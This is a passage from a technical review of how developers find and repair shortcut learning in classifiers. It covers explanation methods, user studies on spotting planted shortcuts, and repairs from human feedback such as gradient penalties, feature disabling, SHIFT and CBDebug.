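Tests on the question-answering model show why a developer may need both kinds of test. Wu and colleagues took the 192 errors in which the model had chosen a wrong item of the right type, and replaced that item with a meaningless "#". In 48% of these cases, the model switched to the correct answer. In 29% it chose another wrong answer, usually a different item of the same type, and in 23% it still chose the same place in the passage, which now contained only the "#".

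So distractors contributed to about half of these errors, even though the model was hardly less accurate on passages that contained them. Deleting the wrong answer is a strong intervention because it nearly forces the model to choose something else, and the experiment had no control edit. But the two results are compatible, because the performance gap compares all passages with and without distractors, while the edit concerns a small set of errors in which the model had already picked a distractor. Collecting more passages with distractors would probably have been a poor use of the developers' time, since the model already handled most of them.

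Conversely, a detector may do badly on real photographs of snowy roads but still find the sign when software adds snow to summer photographs. Something else about the winter photographs, such as low light, may be causing the failures, or the added snow may be too unlike real snow to cause them. Darkening the summer photographs, or photographing the same signs on a bright winter day, would help the developer choose between these explanations before attempting a repair.

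## Looking for hidden shortcuts with explanations of single predictions

The detector's trouble with snow causes errors, which give the developer something to test. A shortcut, such as the sky behind every bird, may cause no errors if the test data contain it too. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), this is often the case. Suppose a hospital prints a small tag on the hand X-rays of young children, and a model that estimates age learns to look for the tag. The errors begin only when a hospital without such tags starts using the model.

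When there are no errors to group, developers turn to explanations of single predictions, hoping to notice that the model relies on something it shouldn't. In a well-known demonstration, an explanation revealed that a model recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) note in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that such successes often involved a shortcut the researchers already knew about or suspected. A developer who receives a finished model usually has no such hint.

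### Three kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores how much each part of one input mattered to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the score $F_k$ for class $k$ changes when a pixel of the image $x$ changes slightly:

$$M(x)=\lvert\nabla_x F_k(x)\rvert$$

Gradient heatmaps tend to be speckled, so SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation traces the output back through the network and drops negative contributions.

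TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures how much a class depends on a concept that the developer chooses, such as "hospital tag". The developer collects images with tags and images without them, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets by the activity $h$ in one of the network's layers. The classifier's weights give a direction $v$ that stands for the concept. TCAV then calculates

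$$S=\nabla_h F_k(h)\cdot v$$

If $S$ is positive, shifting the layer's activations slightly toward the "tag" concept raises the score for class $k$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive, so it describes a whole class, unlike a heatmap.

The third kind ranks the training examples by their influence on one prediction. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test input $x_t$ would change if a training example $x_i$ counted for slightly more:

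$$I(x_t,x_i)=-\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If nearly all the most influential examples for a tagged X-ray also have tags, the model may be relying on the tag. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues calculated them on a simpler model they had trained to imitate the network.

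### People went by the predictions

In their 2020 study of model bugs, Adebayo and colleagues checked heatmaps for the classifier that had learned to tell birds from dogs by the background. Most of the 15 attribution methods highlighted the background. The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and said on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the models.

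| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels in training | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who saw the shortcut model said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Even so, some of them recommended it, and with Integrated Gradients its median rating was the same as the normal model's. People rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Checking the predictions is a sensible way to judge a model, but it can't expose a shortcut that produces correct ones. People may have relied on the predictions because they know what dogs look like. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might behave differently on a task where they can't judge the answer themselves.

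Heatmaps would have been little help with some of the other bugs. Heatmaps from a model trained with the right label for an image looked much like those from a model trained with the wrong one. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same heatmap even after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's later layers with random numbers. A heatmap that neatly outlines a dog may therefore reflect the edges in the photograph more than anything the network has learned.

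### Planted shortcuts

For the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in three kinds of images: hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Their three signals were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They trained each shortcut model on data in which one signal marked one class. Among the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on those of children who had not reached puberty.

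To confirm that a model really used the signal, they calculated a "spurious score". They took images that had no signal and that the model did not assign to the marked class $j$, added the signal, and measured how often the model switched to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl(f(x\text{ with signal})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

If adding a tag to 200 X-rays of older children makes the model classify 180 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. The researchers counted a model as a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

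#### What the explanations revealed

Three measures compare explanations from the two kinds of model.

- The known-signal measure takes images with the signal and compares the shortcut model's explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes images without the signal and compares the shortcut model's explanation with the normal model's. A high value is bad, because a developer who doesn't know about the signal would see nothing unusual.
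- The false-alarm measure takes images with the signal and again compares the two models. A high value is bad, because the normal model then looks as if it relied on the signal too.

The researchers measured the visual similarity of heatmaps on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Tag: gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Blur: guided backpropagation |
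|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

Heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but did badly with the blur. The blur result is less certain than it looks, because an appendix table that appears to make the same comparison gives values between 0.49 and 0.92.

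Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag. The measured similarities support this for guided backpropagation. For the other three methods, a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the shortcut model's heatmaps did look different from the normal model's. That difference might still be useless in practice, because a developer with one model has no normal model to compare it with. Two normal models might also produce different heatmaps, but the paper does not report that comparison.

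The false alarms are a more serious problem. On dog photographs with a tag, gradient heatmaps from the normal model had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal "only the tag" picture, compared with 0.71 for the model that really used the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model had the fault. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a similar result for sound. Explanations located a cough planted as a shortcut in recordings of emotional speech, but they also gave the cough some weight for a model trained on the original recordings. This second result may be accurate, since an unfamiliar noise can affect the predictions of a model that never learned to use it.

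TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and it raised fewer false alarms. It was less reliable at detecting the blur. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between the shortcut and normal models. Someone who didn't think to test for the hospital tag would therefore not discover it from the other scores.

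Influence rankings worked for all three signals when the researchers started from an image containing the signal, because more of the top-ranked training examples then contained it too. But a common quality check for these rankings, the share of top-ranked examples in the same class as the test image, improved when the model relied on a shortcut. A developer who trusted that check would have become more confident in the faulty model.

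#### What people did with them

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. They warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. People saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or, in the control condition, only the predictions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The tests compared mean ratings with the control's, so a result can be significant even when the medians are equal.

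| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential examples | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. The explanations made people more doubtful, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and few developers would stop a launch because of it. Influential examples also lowered the normal model's rating to 3, so they seem to have made people warier of any model. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the shortcut model. The warning may have helped most with TCAV because TCAV can score a suspected signal separately.

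A rating is also an indirect measure of what people noticed. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Likewise, some of those who gave the shortcut model a 3 may have seen the tag in the heatmap and decided that it didn't matter.

### Information that people can't see

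Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. When they tested heatmaps of pure noise on simple drawings of shapes, the noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where a perfect explanation scores 1. As another test, they propose training a classifier to decide from a single explanation whether it came from a shortcut model or a normal one.

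For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), the researchers trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on the other 30 of each. In theory, its loss should approach $1-D_{JS}$, where $D_{JS}$ measures from 0 to 1 how different the two sets of explanations are. The classifiers were seldom accurate enough for that, so the reported score is the share of correct answers, where guessing would give 0.5.

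Every kind of explanation did better than guessing, with scores ranging from 0.57 for concepts to 1.00 for heatmaps, both on a set of simple 3D scenes. On these scenes, the classifier identified shortcut models from heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even when the image had no signal and belonged to an unrelated class, though a person looking at the same heatmaps would see nothing obviously wrong.

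This result shows that the explanations contained information about the shortcut, but it isn't directly comparable to the user study because the classifier had already learned from 70 models with the same planted signal. A team that wanted such a detector for hospital tags would first have to suspect the tags and train dozens of models that relied on them. The team could check its own model with less work by adding a tag to some X-rays and calculating the spurious score.

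### When people did find faults

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave people much more to work with. Eighteen machine-learning practitioners each spent an hour with a model that recognised ten species of bird, and decided whether it was ready for use. The researchers had planted several faults. For example, every training photograph of one woodpecker species contained a cactus.

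The practitioners could open any cell in the model's confusion matrix and compare heatmaps for right and wrong predictions. They could also read a ranked list of features, such as "cactus" or "red crown", which crowdworkers had named from heatmaps. On a search page, they could look up how often a feature occurred with each prediction, and a reference page described how an expert would recognise each species.

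Two-thirds of the participants found bugs. On average, people found 3.5 bugs with a suitable remedy for each, and the most successful found seven. Many combined the sources, for example by getting an idea from one heatmap and checking it against the list of features. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these bugs people would have found from the photographs and the table of confusions alone.

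Most of the bugs participants found had caused visible errors. Participants generally did not think about shortcuts behind correct predictions until the researchers prompted them. Some came across one by accident while investigating an error, and others noticed a strange word such as "water" in the list of features. One participant looked at a few images, decided that the model was biased by colour for most species, and stopped looking for other bugs. Some also assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified image must be a legitimate feature, which is wrong when the model relies on a hidden shortcut.

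Visible errors may also explain a favourable result for heatmaps. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps helped people learn to predict the answers of a model that told huskies from wolves by the background. People studied 15 examples and then predicted the model's answers on new images without heatmaps. By the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had seen no heatmaps. Two other methods, including SmoothGrad, also helped significantly. But the model was wrong on half of the examples, so people could see huskies on snow labelled as wolves. A developer whose test data all contain the shortcut has no such examples.

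None of the six methods helped people predict the model's output when the same kind of test used two similar species of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model used, but not which feature of that part. If the heatmap highlights the ears, the model might be using their shape or their colour.

#### Looking at the outputs without an explanation

Sixt and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation with a very simple alternative, a grid of example pictures. They invented two blocky animals that differ in the position of their legs, and trained a model on pictures in which colour and block shape also partly indicated the species. One group saw the grid, which had 50 pictures sorted into five columns from "very certain" of one species to "very certain" of the other. A second group saw concepts that software had found in the network, shown as highlighted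 regions. The third saw counterfactuals, which are series of generated pictures in which an animal gradually changes until the model changes its answer. Everyone then marked each of five named attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model.

| Share of correct answers | Grid of outputs | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
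| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |

These figures cover the 192 of 240 people whose answers the researchers kept. The grid and counterfactual groups did not differ significantly overall, and the concept group did worse than guessing. Counterfactuals made the colour bias easier to find, but they also changed the background very slightly, and some people took this to mean that the background mattered.

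Many people missed the colour bias because they expected a rule without exceptions. One participant reasoned that colour couldn't be relevant because both species came in blue. Real shortcuts usually have exceptions too, so a developer should check whether a feature makes an answer more likely, not whether it always leads to it.

### Newer studies

Several user studies from 2025 and 2026 test explanations, but people could do well on their tasks and still overlook a shortcut such as a hospital tag. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched highlighted concepts to examples and named them. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information and made them trust the model. *ConceptViz* (2025) had 12 students explore features of a language model and assessed how well the tool helped them understand those features.

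Enouen and Galhotra come closer, because they have participants mark concepts that an image model should not use. But they first explain shortcuts in the instructions, using the example of wolves and snow, and ask participants to look for them, so these participants are like the warned group in the 2022 study. None of these studies gives a reason to expect that people will notice a shortcut they have no reason to suspect.

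Studies without human participants have had mixed results in finding shortcuts. Lee and colleagues say that detecting spurious correlations is a significant challenge for current interpretability methods. They report that sparse autoencoders have shown promise when the shortcut is simple, but often reveal nothing useful on data unlike the training set.

### Listing suspects and testing them

The studies are easier to reconcile if we separate thinking of a possible shortcut from checking whether the model uses it. Explanations helped most with checking, when people knew what to look for and the signal was visible. Balayn and colleagues' participants could also search for a feature and compare many images, although only half of them used the search page. Participants in the 2022 study rated a model from explanations the researchers chose. Developers should therefore list the shortcuts they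 suspect before opening a heatmap, then test each one.

1. List signals that could predict the label without being part of the task. For X-rays, these include tags, scanner types, image borders and the patient's position. People who collected the data often know about such things. A grid of outputs like the one Sixt and colleagues used can suggest more, as can a list of features in words. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, had language models produce such a list from the sounds behind a classifier's decisions, which revealed that one model used laughter to predict applause.
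2. Check whether each signal is more common in one class. A signal equally common in every class is a less likely shortcut. Measurements such as sharpness or brightness can reveal differences like the blur that people may not see.
3. Add the signal to images from other classes, or remove it from images that have it, and calculate how often the prediction changes. Include a control edit, such as a blank rectangle in place of the tag.
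4. If the signal is hard to edit, use TCAV with the signal as the concept, or look at explanations for images that contain it. A heatmap must explain the score for the class that the signal might predict. Because heatmaps can highlight a tag that the model doesn't rely on, a highlighted tag is a reason for further testing.
5. Look for real examples where the signal and the label disagree.

*UNMASK* (2026) turns the last step into a statistical test for text classifiers. For a cue that might make the model predict label $k$, it takes the examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label $y$, and measures how often the model's prediction $\hat y$ is still $k$:

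$$r_{\text{present}}=P(\hat y=k \mid \text{cue present},\; y\neq k)$$

*UNMASK* then compares this rate with the rate when the cue is absent. For example, a model may have learned that the word "festival" signals a positive film review. If it labels as positive 24 of 80 negative reviews that contain the word (30%), but only 40 of 800 that don't (5%), the word is a likely shortcut. The gap could also arise because negative reviews that mention festivals are harder to classify, so *UNMASK* uses this comparison only to decide which cues to test further with edited texts.

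The test needs examples that break the pattern. If the shortcut holds throughout the dataset, the developer has to edit examples or collect new ones. Data from another hospital are especially useful because they can also expose shortcuts that nobody suspected. If accuracy falls sharply on those data, the developer can group the new errors as before, although the drop may also come from differences in patients or equipment.

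## Repairing the model from human feedback

Once a developer has confirmed that a model relies on a hospital tag or misses stop signs in snow, they can fix the problem by changing the data, the training, the finished model or another part of the system. Each kind of repair requires different information from people.

| Repair | What the person provides | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Collect or relabel data | New examples or correct labels | The examples that are needed hardly exist |
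| Reweight examples | A way to tell which examples break the shortcut | Very few examples break it |
| Penalise wrong reasons | Marks on the parts of an input that should not matter | The bad signal overlaps with good evidence |
| Disable a feature | A judgement on whether each feature is relevant | One feature mixes good and bad evidence |
| Replace a component | Correct outputs for that component | Later components can't use the better output |

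To choose a repair, the team needs to know the cause of an error as well as its symptom. If the detector saw too few snowy signs in training, more photographs of them should help. If snow covers the whole sign, no change to the detector will let it identify the sign from one photograph, and the team may need a map of known signs instead.

### Finding the part to repair

When a system chains several models together, an error in the final output can start in any of them. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to compare repairs before building them. People correct a component's output by hand to simulate a better component, and the rest of the system runs on the corrected output.

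They tried this on software that writes captions for photographs. Its first component lists words for what is in the picture. The second writes up to 500 likely captions from those words alone, and the third picks the caption that fits the picture best. Crowdworkers corrected the components' outputs for 1,000 photographs. In separate tasks, crowdworkers rated the captions from before and after the corrections.

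| Component that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word detector | 68.0% |
| Caption writer | 59.3% |
| Caption picker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the word detector to matter more than the caption picker. The full procedure cost $1,850, much less than months of work on the wrong component would cost.

Some corrections made captions worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". When people corrected the list, the caption-writing model produced a caption about a person, because it assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses. Correcting only the words for activities left the share of satisfactory captions almost unchanged, at 57.1%.

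These figures are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because a team may be unable to build a component as good as a crowd of people. A perfect caption picker would also not help with the 19% of photographs for which most workers found no good caption among the ten offered.

### When more data will not help

The most direct way to repair a faulty learned model is to change its training data. In the studies of failure grouping, adding photographs of clear glasses, giving more weight to partly hidden bicycles, and adding images chosen using a failure direction all worked. These repairs depend on finding examples that the model handles badly.

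When a shortcut fits all the data, there are no counterexamples for the model to learn from. For example, if every X-ray of a young child at a hospital has a tag, training on another thousand X-rays from that hospital will only strengthen the model's reliance on the tag. A person can supply the missing information by stating which parts of the input should not affect the answer.

### Penalising wrong reasons

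Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add such statements to the training objective. For each training example $n$, a person marks the parts of the input that should not matter. The mark $A_{nd}$ is 1 if part $d$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$L=-\sum_n \log p_n+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term encourages right answers because it grows when $p_n$, the probability that the model gives to the correct class, is low. The second term encourages right reasons by penalising the model's sensitivity to marked parts of the input. It measures this with $g_{nd}$, the gradient of the sum of all the classes' log probabilities with respect to part $d$, which is similar to the gradients used to make heatmaps. The term is zero for unmarked pixels. If $\lambda_1 = 1000$, a marked pixel with a gradient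 of 0.02 adds 1000 × 0.02² = 0.4, so training pushes that gradient towards zero. The third term is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta$.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits. They put a grey square in a corner of each picture. Its shade revealed the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. A network trained without the penalty scored 99.6% on the training set and 55% on the test set. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and applied the penalty, test accuracy was close to the 96% that the same network reached when trained and tested on normal digits.

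People may not need to mark every example, which would be tedious. In a test where either of two rules could classify small coloured pictures, marking about 1,000 of them, or 5% of the data, made the network switch rules. Marking 50 was enough when every training batch included some marked pictures.

Developers normally choose the $\lambda_1$ that gives the highest accuracy on validation data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, the highest-scoring model may still use it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size. If $\lambda_1$ is far too high, the model ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

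They also offer a method for people who don't know what to mark. The software trains one model, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, and trains a second model that has to rely on other inputs. After several rounds, an expert looks at the models and picks the one with the best reasons for its predictions. On the digits with grey squares, the second model matched normal accuracy, but by the last round the models had started using the squares again in some cases.

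The penalty works best when a person can easily mark the unwanted signal, such as a grey square. But if a model recognises a fox by the colour of its ears when it should use their shape, the same pixels carry both signals, and marking them would remove both.

### Correcting explanations one at a time

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) turn such feedback into a continuing exchange, which they call explanatory interactive learning. The software picks an example and shows the model's prediction with an explanation, and a person checks both.

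- If the prediction and the explanation are right, the person does nothing.
- If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the correct label.
- If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have counted.

Ordinary labelling misses the last case. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons (2020)* extends the approach to deep networks and calls this case the main target. The software makes copies of the example with the same label, but replaces the marked part with random content or content from another example. For a tagged X-ray, the copies might have different tags or none. Adding copies works with any type of classifier, whereas the gradient penalty needs a model with gradients. But somebody has to decide how to alter the marked part without spoiling the rest.

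On pictures of clothing with grey squares in the corners, adding one altered copy of each training picture raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. With more copies, accuracy slightly exceeded the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty. However, all these corrections were made by software, without error. The 17 students in the accompanying study watched a prepared series of predictions and said whether they thought the system had learned the right rule, but made no corrections themselves. Without explanations, 35% thought it had. The share was 65% when the explanations settled on the right rule and 12% when they never did.

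The effect of corrections also depended on the form of the model. In a simulated test with two possible rules, corrections clearly steered a sparse model towards the intended rule but had little effect on a model whose training tends to spread weight over many features. Teso and Kersting conclude that feedback helps only if the model can represent the right rule clearly.

#### Does the order of examples distort people's corrections?

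In this kind of exchange, the software determines what people see first. Someone who sees many errors early might distrust the model from then on, and someone who sees none might stop checking. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether this happens. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues ran two experiments with 713 people in total for *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025).

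Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing a face and a box that supposedly showed which part a classifier had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were right. One group saw most of the wrong boxes in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them spread evenly throughout.

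The order made almost no difference to the quality of the corrections. On average, people's boxes covered 75% to 76% of the face in all three groups. The clearest effect was on difficult photographs where the model's box was wrong. The boxes of people who saw many errors early overlapped the wrong box by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups, so early errors made people slightly less inclined to follow the model. The difficulty of the photograph mattered far more. People covered 88% of the face in easy photographs and 62% in hard ones.

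In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed the model had been updated in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. Coverage in the second session averaged 78% in every group, and the first session had no significant effect on how closely people followed the model.

A team can therefore worry less about the order of examples than about whether people can judge them, and shuffling is an easy precaution. But the experiments used no real classifier, so Pesenti and colleagues could not test whether the corrections would have repaired one. Finding a face also takes no expertise, and first impressions may have more influence on judgments that require it, such as whether a shadow on an X-ray is legitimate evidence.

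### Switching off features

Correcting single examples can miss a fault that affects thousands of others. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) ask people to judge the model's features instead. Their text classifiers had 30 features each, and the software drew a word cloud for each feature from the phrases that activated it most. For each cloud, ten crowdworkers said which class it suggested, if any. If the majority's answer did not match the class the feature supported, the software disabled the feature.

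The repair changes only the last layer:

$$p=\operatorname{softmax}\bigl((W\odot Q)f+b\bigr)$$

Here $f$ contains the feature values, $W$ the weights, $b$ the starting values and $p$ the probabilities of the classes. $Q$ starts as a grid of ones the same size as $W$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. Setting a column of $Q$ to zero removes one feature from every class. The software then retrains the last layer on the original data without the disabled features.

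One classifier that labeled biographies as surgeon or nurse often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. After about 11 of its 30 features were disabled based on crowdworkers' answers, a measure of the gender difference in false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

The same procedure backfired on a classifier of abusive language that tended to treat texts about women as abusive. Disabling 12 features based on crowdworkers' answers increased the gender bias. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, so a reader could reasonably call them relevant. The instructions had told crowdworkers not to treat gendered words as evidence, but they couldn't disable only the gendered part of a feature. When one annotator disabled all 18 features with gendered words, most measures of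 bias fell, but the F1 score also fell by about 4%.

A third test shows how easily a developer could reject a good repair. The classifier separated Christian from atheist discussion posts, partly by using the names of frequent posters. After the repair, its F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same collection. On web pages about the same subjects, where those names were useless, the score rose from 0.731 to 0.799.

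#### Features inside a language model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) apply the idea inside a language model in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using a method called SHIFT. They use sparse autoencoder features, hoping that each will carry only one kind of evidence. SHIFT has four steps.

1. Estimate how much each feature $a$ contributes to a classifier's accuracy, and keep the features with large effects.
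2. Have a person read the texts that activate each of these features and the words it promotes.
3. Set the features that the person calls irrelevant to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data.

The first step uses the change in a measure $m$, such as the loss on the correct label, when a feature is set to zero:

$$\text{IE}(m;a;x)=m\bigl(x\mid \text{do}(a=0)\bigr)-m(x)$$

If removing the feature raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.9, the feature's effect is 0.7. Running the model once per feature would be slow, so the software estimates the effects from gradients.

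Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on an extreme shortcut. All the professors in the training biographies were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels fit either profession or gender as the task. The classifier, built on the small model Pythia-70M, relied on 67 features, 55 of which the researchers judged irrelevant. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy among these four groups.

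| Classifier | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off, chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features off, ranked with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, although its training data contained no male nurses or female professors. Choosing features by reading them also worked better for the worst-performing group than ranking them with gender labels. But the researchers who read the features had set up the shortcut themselves, so they knew to look for gender. Someone who didn't know this might keep more of the 55 features.

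*Decoding Dark Matter (2024)* reports better editing with autoencoders specialised for one subject area. It replaces human judgement with an automatic ranking based on a balanced set of data with gender labels. The result is therefore evidence that the features are better, but not that people can interpret them. A team with such a set could also train on it directly.

### Removing concepts and retraining with CBDebug

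Concept bottleneck models use named concepts that a person can judge, but deleting the bad ones may not be enough. Enouen and Galhotra developed CBDebug, which also uses the person's deletions to guide retraining. They tested it mainly on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land.

Six computer science graduate students reviewed two kinds of model and marked the concepts unrelated to the birds. PIP-Net shows each concept as a set of typical image patches, and Post-hoc CBM lists concepts as phrases, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "forest".

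CBDebug deletes the marked concepts but keeps their scores for every training picture. A picture with a high "forest" score probably has trees in it, so the scores serve as rough background labels, and nobody has to label the pictures by hand.

#### Reweighting and altering the pictures

The next step, permutation weighting, gives more weight to pictures that break the link between background and bird. The software takes the list of concept scores and bird labels, and makes a second list in which it shuffles the labels. In the shuffled list, background and bird have no connection. A small classifier then learns to tell which list a row came from. If it gives picture $i$ a probability $\eta_i$ of belonging to the shuffled list, the picture's weight is

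$$u_i=\frac{\eta_i}{1-\eta_i}$$

A water bird in a forest is much more common in the shuffled list, so its $\eta_i$ might be 0.8 and its weight 4. A water bird on a lake might have an $\eta_i$ of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25.

The sizes of the four groups show how large the weights would have to be. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 1,113 show water birds and 3,554 have land backgrounds. If bird type and background were unrelated, about 825 pictures would show water birds on land (1,113 × 3,554 ÷ 4,795). There are only 56, so each would need a weight of 14.7. The last column gives the average weights from one student's session.

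| Group | Pictures | Weight that would remove the link | Average weight in CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Land bird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Water bird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights correct only part of the imbalance, probably because the concept scores describe the background imperfectly. Very large weights would also make training depend on a few dozen pictures.

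CBDebug therefore alters some of the pictures with low weights. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches of the unwanted concepts, and for Post-hoc CBM, it blends in a picture of an unwanted concept. For example, it might blend bamboo into a picture of a water bird on a lake. The label stays the same, so the background becomes a less reliable clue. CBDebug then retrains the model on the weighted and altered pictures.

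#### Results on Waterbirds

The table gives worst-group accuracy with its standard deviation, across three training runs for the original models and six students' sessions for the rest.

| Method | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 25.8% ± 3.0 |
| Removal only | 74.4% ± 2.2 | 13.9% ± 15.8 |
| Removal and plain retraining | 72.5% ± 1.0 | 33.2% ± 6.4 |
| Reweighting without altered pictures | 74.2% ± 4.8 | 55.6% ± 15.2 |
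| Altered pictures without reweighting | 75.5% ± 2.9 | 25.9% ± 11.4 |
| CBDebug | 79.4% ± 4.3 | 51.9% ± 16.2 |

Removal alone nearly halved the worst-group accuracy of Post-hoc CBM. That model used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, and Enouen and Galhotra suggest that it had relied on the shortcut instead of other useful concepts. The remaining weights had also been fitted to work with the deleted ones. If a model has relied on "sea" and "lake" to recognise water birds, removing both may leave it with little basis for predicting "water bird".

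Plain retraining lets the model adjust, but using the background still improves its results on the training pictures. Before the repair, the top concepts for land birds in Post-hoc CBM included "forest" and "tree". After removal and plain retraining, "bamboo" replaced them. On a set of cat and dog pictures, where cats were more often indoors, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". With CBDebug, the top five concepts for land birds all described the birds.

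SHIFT's classifier improved after plain retraining on even more lopsided data. The difference may be that little of the shortcut was left for retraining to use. After the researchers switched off 55 of 67 features, the classifier's output matched gender only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

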